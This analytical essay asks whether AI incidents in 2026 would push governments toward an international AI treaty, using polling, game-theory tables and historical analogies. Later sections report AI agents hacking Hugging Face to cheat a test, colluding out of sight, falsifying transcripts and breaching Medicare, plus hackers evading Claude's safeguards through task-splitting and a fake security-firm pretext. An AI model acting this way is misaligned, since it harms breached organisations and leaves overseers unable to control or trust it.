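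We can't safely infer that a harmful accident would prompt more government action than ChatGPT, a harmless chatbot, did. Governments gave up almost nothing by signing a declaration, whereas a binding limit would require them to give up a possible lead. ChatGPT made that lead look more valuable and set off the commercial race that a treaty would now have to slow down.

The same race led some people to put their hopes in preparation. One writer on a forum for effective altruists had been slightly against talking to governments about AGI, fearing that they would invest in it. After ChatGPT, that fear seemed out of date, and the writer urged people to prepare governments to respond to a warning shot within weeks. Officials in different countries would get to know one another, and lawyers would draft treaties that were almost ready to sign. Officials would also get used to the idea of force against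 a data centre that broke the rules, so that a rival would not mistake a strike for an attempt to gain an advantage. The writer, who was not a diplomat, admitted not knowing how to arrange any of this.

### What the hopeful expect now

The July 2026 incident was the first that people widely called a warning shot at the time. Theo Bearman, a researcher and former British official, called it a "quintessential" warning shot, and OpenAI used the term in its August report (Muncaster 2026, *OpenAI*). The incident also counts against the strongest pessimistic view, that an AI dangerous enough to matter wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could catch. These models broke out to cheat on a test, people caught them, and the immediate damage was limited, though much more capable systems might behave differently.

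But most people who called the incident a warning shot were demanding action, not predicting it. Bearman wanted the most powerful models regulated, including those companies use internally. Wildeford wanted the government to be able to see what companies were building. A government could do either without consulting another.

The calls for international action came later. Koh and Walton published their call for urgent legal work on 16 September. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* the next day. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They pointed out that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and said it must now govern AI too. They think the warnings governments have already had are enough to justify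 starting.

The head of an AI company, whom Russell doesn't name, made a bolder prediction to him, that governments wouldn't step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This person regarded such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative was that governments would never step in. The remark is second-hand, and its source has no special knowledge of diplomacy. But it shows that some of the people building AI expect a very large disaster, far worse than anything that happened in July, to be necessary before governments act.

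### One incident or several

Optimists can argue that there will be many AI incidents and that only one has to lead to an international agreement. Pessimists usually ask whether a particular disaster would do so.

Suppose that each of the five links between an event and an agreement (timing, notice, attribution, shared restraint and a workable agreement) has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. One incident then has a 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, chance of leading to an agreement. With five independent incidents, the chance that at least one leads to an agreement is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)⁵, or about 0.60. So an agreement can be more likely than not even if each incident is unlikely to produce one.

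The result changes if the same obstacle can block shared restraint after every incident. Suppose the rivalry between the United States and China either allows restraint after all five incidents or prevents it after all five. If there is a 70% chance that it allows restraint, and each of the other four links independently has a 70% chance of holding after each incident, the probability that at least one incident leads to shared restraint is 0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.7⁴)⁵], or about 0.52. If there is only a 20% chance that the rivalry allows restraint, the probability is about 0.15.

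| Assumption | One incident | Five incidents | Very many incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident is a fresh try | 0.17 | 0.60 | Close to 1 |
| Rivalry blocks all or none, with a 70% chance of none | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Rivalry blocks all or none, with a 20% chance of none | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| All five links hold every time or fail every time | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

More incidents would help if earlier ones failed to prompt an agreement through bad luck, for example because they happened in a busy news week or left no usable evidence. But however many occur, the chance of an agreement can't exceed the chance that no lasting obstacle stands in the way.

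Notice and attribution seem to vary from one incident to the next. The mistaken intelligence about the Chinese ship stayed out of the news for months, while OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face five days after Hugging Face reported it. Shared restraint looks much less likely to change with each incident. Trump still opposed global rules in November 2026, after a summer and autumn of incidents. For a binding treaty, the evidence therefore favours the third row of the table over the first, though the 20% figure is only illustrative. For something like the incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up, rivalry is a smaller obstacle, and the first two rows are more realistic.

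Even long-lasting obstacles eventually end. Oil-spill legislation passed after being stuck for fourteen years, so five incidents spread over two presidencies offer a better chance than five in one summer. Later incidents may also be more likely to prompt action. Britain founded its AI safety institute after ChatGPT to reduce the chance that sudden advances would surprise the government, so the institute may help officials notice and understand a later warning. If such improvements raised the probability of each link from 70% to 80%, a single incident's chance of prompting action would roughly double.

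The number of tries also depends on how many incidents people hear about. An OpenAI employee told Booth that July's incident felt like a big warning shot from outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. State laws in California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents only if they risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature originally passed would have made OpenAI disclose the July incident, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Stricter reporting rules would give governments more warnings even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

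### Hoping for a disaster

John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, once said he hoped that "something bad happens" and that AI's responsibility for it would be undeniable. Many people find this hope repugnant. An event bad enough to frighten governments might kill thousands of people who had no say in whether the lesson was worth it. Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan, because it might come too late or never come, and people who count on it may neglect work that could succeed without it.

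Most people who hold the hopeful view answer that expecting a disaster isn't the same as wanting one. Russell repeats the remark about Chernobyl to reproach governments. In February 2026 he said it was a total dereliction of duty for them to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). People who plan for warning shots say that nobody should cause one, and that a good strategy should work even if none comes. Drafting a treaty and getting to know foreign counterparts are useful either way.

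This is a good answer for planners, but a worse one for the company head who regards a disaster as the best case and keeps building the technology that might cause it. Russell says an executive who stopped alone would lose investors and the company without doing any good. That may be true, but each government makes the same argument about stopping before the others do.

Campaigners invite the Lemoine effect if they call every minor incident a warning shot, but if they wait for an unmistakable one, they may use the phrase too late. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which incidents deserve it.

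## The case that incidents will bring partisan dispute, blame of rivals and faster racing

After an AI incident, Democrats and Republicans could fight over what it meant. A frightened government could blame another country for it, or conclude that it needed stronger AI sooner. People who expect these outcomes think the public will notice incidents but draw lessons that make an agreement harder. By contrast, the company head who told Stuart Russell that governments would step in only after a disaster like Chernobyl assumed that frightened governments would hold AI back.

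### How voters take cues

Most voters have no time to work out what the hacking of a company implies about superintelligence, if anything. They can instead look at what politicians they trust make of it, which political scientists call taking cues. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that when leaders agree, people who follow politics closely move towards the shared view, whatever their party. When leaders disagree, those same people divide along party lines, because they are the ones who hear what their own side thinks.

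The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strongly party loyalty can affect people's views of a policy in *Party Over Policy* (2003). Students read about either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. When Cohen didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When he told them which party supported the programme, they mostly followed their party, even if it backed a programme they would otherwise have disliked, yet they believed they had judged it on its merits.

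Agreement between voters can disappear after leaders take sides. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, Democrats were more than 30 percentage points more likely to say so, even though the scientific evidence had grown stronger. Voters could split over AI in the same way. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that President Trump has already resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

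### What Americans thought before and after the summer of 2026

A year before the incidents of summer 2026, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally worried about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 Americans how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about half of each party said they were more concerned than excited, Mahoning Matters reported. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 59% of Republicans gave that answer.

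The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The parties differed by only a few points on most safety questions. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that 72% in each party wanted mandatory safety tests before companies release a model.

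AI then became a bigger political issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked how many Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose six points over the same ten months, to 66%. The July disclosure alone probably doesn't explain the rise in priority, since most of it came well afterward. By September, company heads were also calling for a slowdown.

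Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

Worry about extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. In the latest survey, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide party gap over how serious the risks are, with independents in between.

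Other polls from the same weeks found both disagreement and common ground. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September, in which similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that compared 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and Trump.

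| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Mahoning Matters |
| June 2026 | Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% | Tech.co |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
| September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
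| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| October 2026 | Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 商傳媒 |
| October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |

The gaps are wider after the summer than before it, but the questions are different. Nearly everybody will agree that Congress should address a risk, but people can easily disagree about whether it is "very serious". Part of the gap also predates the incidents. An earlier YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans worried that some technology would end the human race. The figures for liberals and conservatives make a better comparison, though a lot besides the incidents happened in the three years between them.

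Conservatives in those figures did not become less worried, as they might have if they saw AI risk as a liberal cause. Most Republicans also want more regulation than Trump does. One reason may be that they hear two messages from their own side. Trump's ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action on AI, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Zaller argues that voters split along party lines when the parties' leaders send clear, opposing messages, but Republican leaders haven't yet sent a clear one.

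Still, there are some signs that voters take cues on AI from their party's leaders. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal that Pew Research Center reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Voters often trust the government more when their own party runs it. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and Axios (2026) found that the gap had grown to 12 points two years later. Yet the gap for Anthropic was only one point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its model. If Republicans were closely following their leaders on AI, Anthropic should have been much less popular with them.

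Either party might still decide that fighting over AI would win votes. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. AP-NORC found almost no advantage, with 23% trusting the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. If Democrats come to believe the Rasmussen result, they will have a reason to blame each new incident on Trump, and Republicans will have a reason to play it down.

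### Agreement at home, disagreement about abroad

The widest party gap in the AI Policy Institute's June poll concerned other countries. 72% of Republicans supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware, compared with 61% of Democrats. Democrats were more supportive of international coordination.

Voters' answers depend heavily on how pollsters describe China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that respondents to a Politico poll in September were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

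Neither result rules out support for a treaty, because a treaty would bind China too. The University of Maryland research centre CISSM (2025) found that majorities of both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. A ban on one kind of weapon is easier to picture than a limit on training AI models, and it would not require anyone to give up a lead in AI as a whole. But the finding suggests that many Republicans would accept a specific agreement, even if they are less keen than Democrats on coordination in general.

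Partisan dispute over AI may also be weaker outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including China, found that political ideology did not affect support for regulating AI. But American opinion matters more than most for a treaty, because the US Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority, which neither party has held since the 1960s. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon it.

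### Does hearing about an incident change minds?

An experiment that told one group of voters about an incident and left another uninformed could separate the incident's effect from everything else in the news, which polls taken before and after can't do. The closest thing to such an experiment so far is a set of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to arguments about AI.

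In the first round, the script backed up its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the second round, the details of the Hugging Face incident had come out, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the models' escape. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". People who had dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering now found it plausible. Most hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

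The new script worked with both conservatives and liberals, which is encouraging for people who hope that incidents will unite voters. The result also fits *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which found little strong evidence that experts' well-publicised warnings had made the public more interested in regulation. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to hear the story or not, changed other parts of the script between rounds, and doesn't give the number of participants in its summary. Participants also heard the story from a moderator, before any politician had told them what to think of it. Outside a focus group, they would probably hear the story and politicians' views of it at the same time.

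Randomised experiments have mostly tested imaginary crises, on very few people. In one pair of studies, with 39 and 40 Americans, neither of two exercises significantly changed attitudes to international cooperation on AI. The first led people to ask whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. In the second, they played a US president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. A study with about 20 people in each group will more often than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a persuasive message.

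*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study of 42 people from an online LessWrong group, had a more hopeful result. Those who first read about a crisis gave higher probabilities to US–China cooperation on AI (p = 0.04). However, 38% of them also authorised a military strike in the imagined crisis. The participants were far from typical voters, and they were predicting cooperation rather than saying whether they supported it.

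### Congress and the "globalist" charge

Voters' agreement on regulation hasn't yet produced much agreement in Congress. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

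Democrats lead two of the proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. It is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that Republicans in Congress aren't simply holding out for weaker rules. Still, one backer is very few given that about 60% of Republican voters say they want stricter regulation.

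Voters may not punish their representatives for this. In Navigator's October poll, 21% of respondents put AI among their top five priorities, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. A politician can ignore what most voters want on an issue if few will base their vote on it.

Some opponents dismiss the incidents as a pretext, saying that people exaggerate the danger of AI to justify handing power to international bodies. In the subtitle of *The “Rogue AI” Scare* (2026), Kyrylenko asks whether the scare is a threat, hype or a "New Globalist Push". The piece appeared in The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, a right-wing group that has long wanted the United States to leave the United Nations.

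The charge is hard to shake off because there is some truth in it. Many people do hope that a frightening incident will lead to international control of AI, and they have drafted agreements in readiness. People who oppose such control therefore have a reason to doubt that the incident shows a real danger. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found this pattern with climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one experiment, 22% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market policy. An AI incident may likewise convince fewer Republicans if it comes with a proposal for a United Nations agency. This is a problem for people who want a treaty ready before an incident, because visible preparation could make the warning look staged.

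This suspicion is a minority view for now. About half of respondents to the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. But international bodies aren't popular as regulators. When Navigator asked people to pick the three institutions they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and only 21% chose an international organisation.

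### Blaming a rival

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. If people fear human culprits more than machines, an incident caused by a foreign government will probably turn into a dispute with that government.

An early example came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported a largely AI-run hacking operation it had discovered that September. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into only a few of them. To get past the model's safeguards, they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model it was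 working for a legitimate security firm.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model's output sometimes included made-up login details, or public information labelled as secret.

Readers could take at least two warnings from the report. One was that an AI agent could carry out most of an espionage campaign, which ought to worry Beijing as much as Washington. The other was that China was using American AI to spy on the West, and this was easy for Washington to act on. The Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, stressing that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for nearly a whole operation.

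China's foreign ministry said it wasn't familiar with the report and that China opposed hacking, and the embassy in Washington denied involvement. Chinese officials had little reason to respond by discussing the danger of AI agents, because doing so might have seemed to concede the accusation. The accuser was also an American company that had just stopped serving Chinese-owned firms and wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China.

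Sceptics elsewhere had different objections. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence others could check. Other researchers complained that the company hadn't published the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, and doubted that hackers could get so much more out of the model than other users could. When Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open-source models out of existence.

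Within days, people had treated the same report as an argument for regulation, an argument against China, a slander and a sales pitch. The attack did little damage. A worse one might have drawn a narrower range of reactions, but it might also have made the blame more bitter, as happened in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, a far greater disaster.

Blame doesn't always prevent agreement. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply by 2016, though the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.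 It also covered only theft for commercial gain, so each side remained free to spy on the other's government. Blame can apparently help to produce a narrow agreement about the behaviour that caused offence, but it seems much less likely to produce one that limits a technology the accuser wants to keep.

### Sputnik and DeepSeek

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans had already read about Soviet nuclear weapons and a Soviet long-range missile test, but these had made little impression. Sputnik made a stronger one, because a country that could put a satellite overhead could presumably launch a nuclear warhead too. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, who ran the US Navy's research office, dismissed Sputnik as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which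 put large sums into science teaching. The National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959.

Party politics added to the pressure. President Eisenhower, a Republican, tried to calm the public, while Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on how the country had fallen behind. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the end of 1961 American intelligence had found that the gap favoured the United States. An opposition party can nearly always accuse a president of weakness towards a rival, so when an incident divides the parties, both may compete to sound tougher instead of one calling for restraint.

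The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but not until 1967, ten years after Sputnik. A delay that long could easily be fatal to an agreement on AI.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as the best publicly available American one. DeepSeek said the final training run for the underlying model had cost less than $6 million. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring forward some releases. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, much of it on AI.

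DeepSeek mostly strengthened the case for what companies and the government were already doing. Trump had signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI four days before Nvidia's shares crashed, and OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion data-centre project two days before the order.

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee describes AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players as China's Sputnik moment. Two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion in May 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

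All three were demonstrations of capability by a foreign rival, and nobody was hurt. They are good evidence that a country will speed up when another seems to be ahead, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to an accident. Sputnik, for example, was a deliberate launch that worked as intended. If an American company lost control of its own model and it did serious damage in the United States, there might be no foreign lead to catch up with.

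### How an attack becomes a reason for more AI

A cyberattack can speed up AI development even if no rival is ahead. Suppose hackers use AI to find weaknesses in software faster than people can repair them. Defenders then need AI that works as fast as the attackers', and preferably better AI, so that they can find each weakness first. Since attackers will eventually get stronger models, defenders keep their advantage only as long as their own models keep improving. On this argument, a country has to develop AI faster to protect itself from attacks that use AI.

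Each step is reasonable, but a model good at finding weaknesses in its owner's software is also good at finding them in a rival's. The rival can't tell what the model is for, so it builds a stronger one. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and countries can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

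The argument for defensive AI is incomplete, however, because defenders can do a lot with existing models, by giving them to hospitals and power companies first and by repairing software sooner. A treaty could allow this and still limit the training of more powerful models. If attackers can't get more powerful models either, defenders need them less. But a government that has just suffered an attack would have to trust that the limit also bound the attacker.

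### When fear leads to restraint and when to racing

A simple game shows how much depends on that trust. Two countries each choose to restrain AI development or to race. Leaving accidents aside, each gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country that races also imposes an expected accident loss, *d*, on both countries, because an AI that escaped control wouldn't stop at a border. If both race, each loses 2*d*. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is B's.

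| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −*d*, 4 − *d* |
| **A races** | 4 − *d*, −*d* | 2 − 2*d*, 2 − 2*d* |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 − *d* from racing, so it prefers restraint when *d* is above 1. If B races, A gets −*d* from restraint and 2 − 2*d* from racing, so it prefers restraint only when *d* is above 2. The same is true for B. Each country therefore races regardless of what the other does if *d* is below 1, and chooses restraint regardless if *d* is above 2. If *d* is between 1 and 2, each chooses restraint only if it trusts the other to do the same.

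How much trust a country needs depends on *d*. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A's expected gain from restraining instead of racing is *p*(*d* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(*d* − 2), or *d* + *p* − 2. So A restrains if *p* is greater than 2 − *d*.

| Perceived accident loss *d* | Chance of the other restraining above which a country restrains |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Races even if certain |
| 1.2 | 80% |
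| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 20% |
| 2.5 | Restrains even if certain that the other will race |

An incident that frightens both countries can raise *d*, and it can also raise *p* if each sees the other's alarm. But partisan dispute lowers *p*, because a rival has less reason to rely on a deal if it expects the next American president to reverse it, as Trump reversed Biden's executive order. Blame also lowers *p*, since a government that has just accused its rival of an attack is unlikely to expect restraint from it.

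Suppose that only A is alarmed. Its *d* rises from 0.5 to 1.5, while B's stays at 0.5. B will race whatever happens, and A knows it. By its own estimate, A gets −1.5 if it restrains and 2 − 3 = −1 if it races, so it races too. If A's *d* rises to 2.5, A will restrain alone, because −2.5 is better than −3. B then gets 3.5 by its own estimate, compared with 1 when both raced. So B gains from frightening A, and A has a reason to distrust any warning that comes from B. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups similarly worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which would be the best choice in the game if inspectors could make *p* high enough.

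An incident can also make falling behind look worse. Suppose a country that restrains while the other races now gets −*k* before accidents, instead of 0. It restrains if *p* is greater than (2 + *k* − *d*)/(1 + *k*). Take a country with *d* = 1.5 that gives its rival a 60% chance of restraining. With *k* = 0 it needs more than 50%, so it restrains. Then an AI-assisted attack shuts down its power grid. The country now thinks AI is more dangerous, and *d* rises to 1.7. But it also sees what a rival with better AI could do to it, and *k* rises to 1. It now needs more than (2 + 1 − 1.7)/2, or 65%, so it races even though it is more afraid of AI than before.

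A demonstration like DeepSeek's could have a similar effect by making winning more attractive. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 4, a country will restrain itself only if *d* is above 2, even if it trusts its rival completely.

In these terms, the warning most likely to lead to an agreement is an accident that frightens both countries without suggesting that either could use the same AI to defeat the other. The Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this, because no government was behind it. But it also showed how well the models could hack, so a defence ministry could have raised its estimate of *k* as much as its estimate of *d*.

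Real governments have more than two choices, and they can respond to each other over time. They can also agree on a hotline while both continue to race, because a hotline makes accidents less harmful without changing who is ahead. But if the hotline makes racing seem safer and lowers *d* from 1.2 to 0.9, two governments that might have held back if they trusted each other will now race even with that trust.

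## Whether governments would agree on what happened and what part AI played

An accident can make two rival governments more cautious only if both believe that it was an accident and that AI caused it. They could disagree about what happened, whether much the same thing would have happened without AI, and whether the event shows a wider danger or only a repairable fault.

Computer records can show that one company's system broke into another's. No record can directly show whether AI made the difference, because that depends on what would have happened if nobody had used it. Whether the incident points to a wider danger depends on how other systems would behave, including more capable ones that nobody has built yet. A government can therefore accept the records and still deny that the incident was a warning.

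### Two accounts of the July incident

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and said they were after the answers to a test of hacking skill. Five weeks later, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, gave a different account in a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026). They concluded that the agents (separate running copies of the models) could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 joined the attack.

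OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. It added that many agents kept going because of what they had read about the scorer. OpenAI's actual scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to beat, so the attack gained them nothing.

It could matter to a government whether a model stole an answer sheet or hundreds of agents worked together to deceive their evaluator. The first is a kind of shortcut developers have known about for at least a decade, while the second sounds much more like what safety researchers warn about.

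OpenAI was also slow to learn that it was responsible. According to Forlini, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. If the two companies had been rival governments, the one responsible could have sincerely but wrongly denied it.

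In late May, one OpenAI team had already noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests. The people in charge of that response did not know what the agents had been doing with the message board.

The outside inquiry was also limited. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier episodes in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits it worried that the report might discourage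 companies from inviting outsiders in again.

The researchers also had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these agents were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained passages that OpenAI's agents had successfully falsified, though only on a small scale. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the AI altered the evidence, a problem air crash investigators don't have with aircraft.

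### Who held the evidence, and for how long

The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs.

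On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff found the message the next day in a routine check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Investigators were still trying to find out which other systems the agent had reached. Three other government systems were at risk, according to the headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

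These dates help to settle whether the breach was strictly a loss of control. OpenAI could presumably have switched the agent off at any moment, but nobody there seems to have known there was anything to stop, so the effect was the same as if the company had been unable to stop it.

OpenAI's admission in July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-in. A fourth case emerged in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

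| Intrusion | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Three Claude cases | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Claude case | January | August | September |

Only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion on its own. In the other cases, the developer knew first and decided when to tell anyone.

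Outsiders who investigate without the developer's help do not get far. In another case, AI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Many of their accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. The Next Web called these clues suggestive rather than conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name and the cloud service has many other customers. The way the accounts worked together was better evidence that they were AI agents, but it did not show who ran them.

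European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models within 15 days, and the most serious within two. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether the company had met the deadline. OpenAI had earlier refused to tell two members of the US Congress whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack.

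A company may disclose an incident late because the search took time, but a rival government cannot easily tell a slow search from concealment. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and finding a handful of break-ins among so many is hard.

### Whether agents "go rogue"

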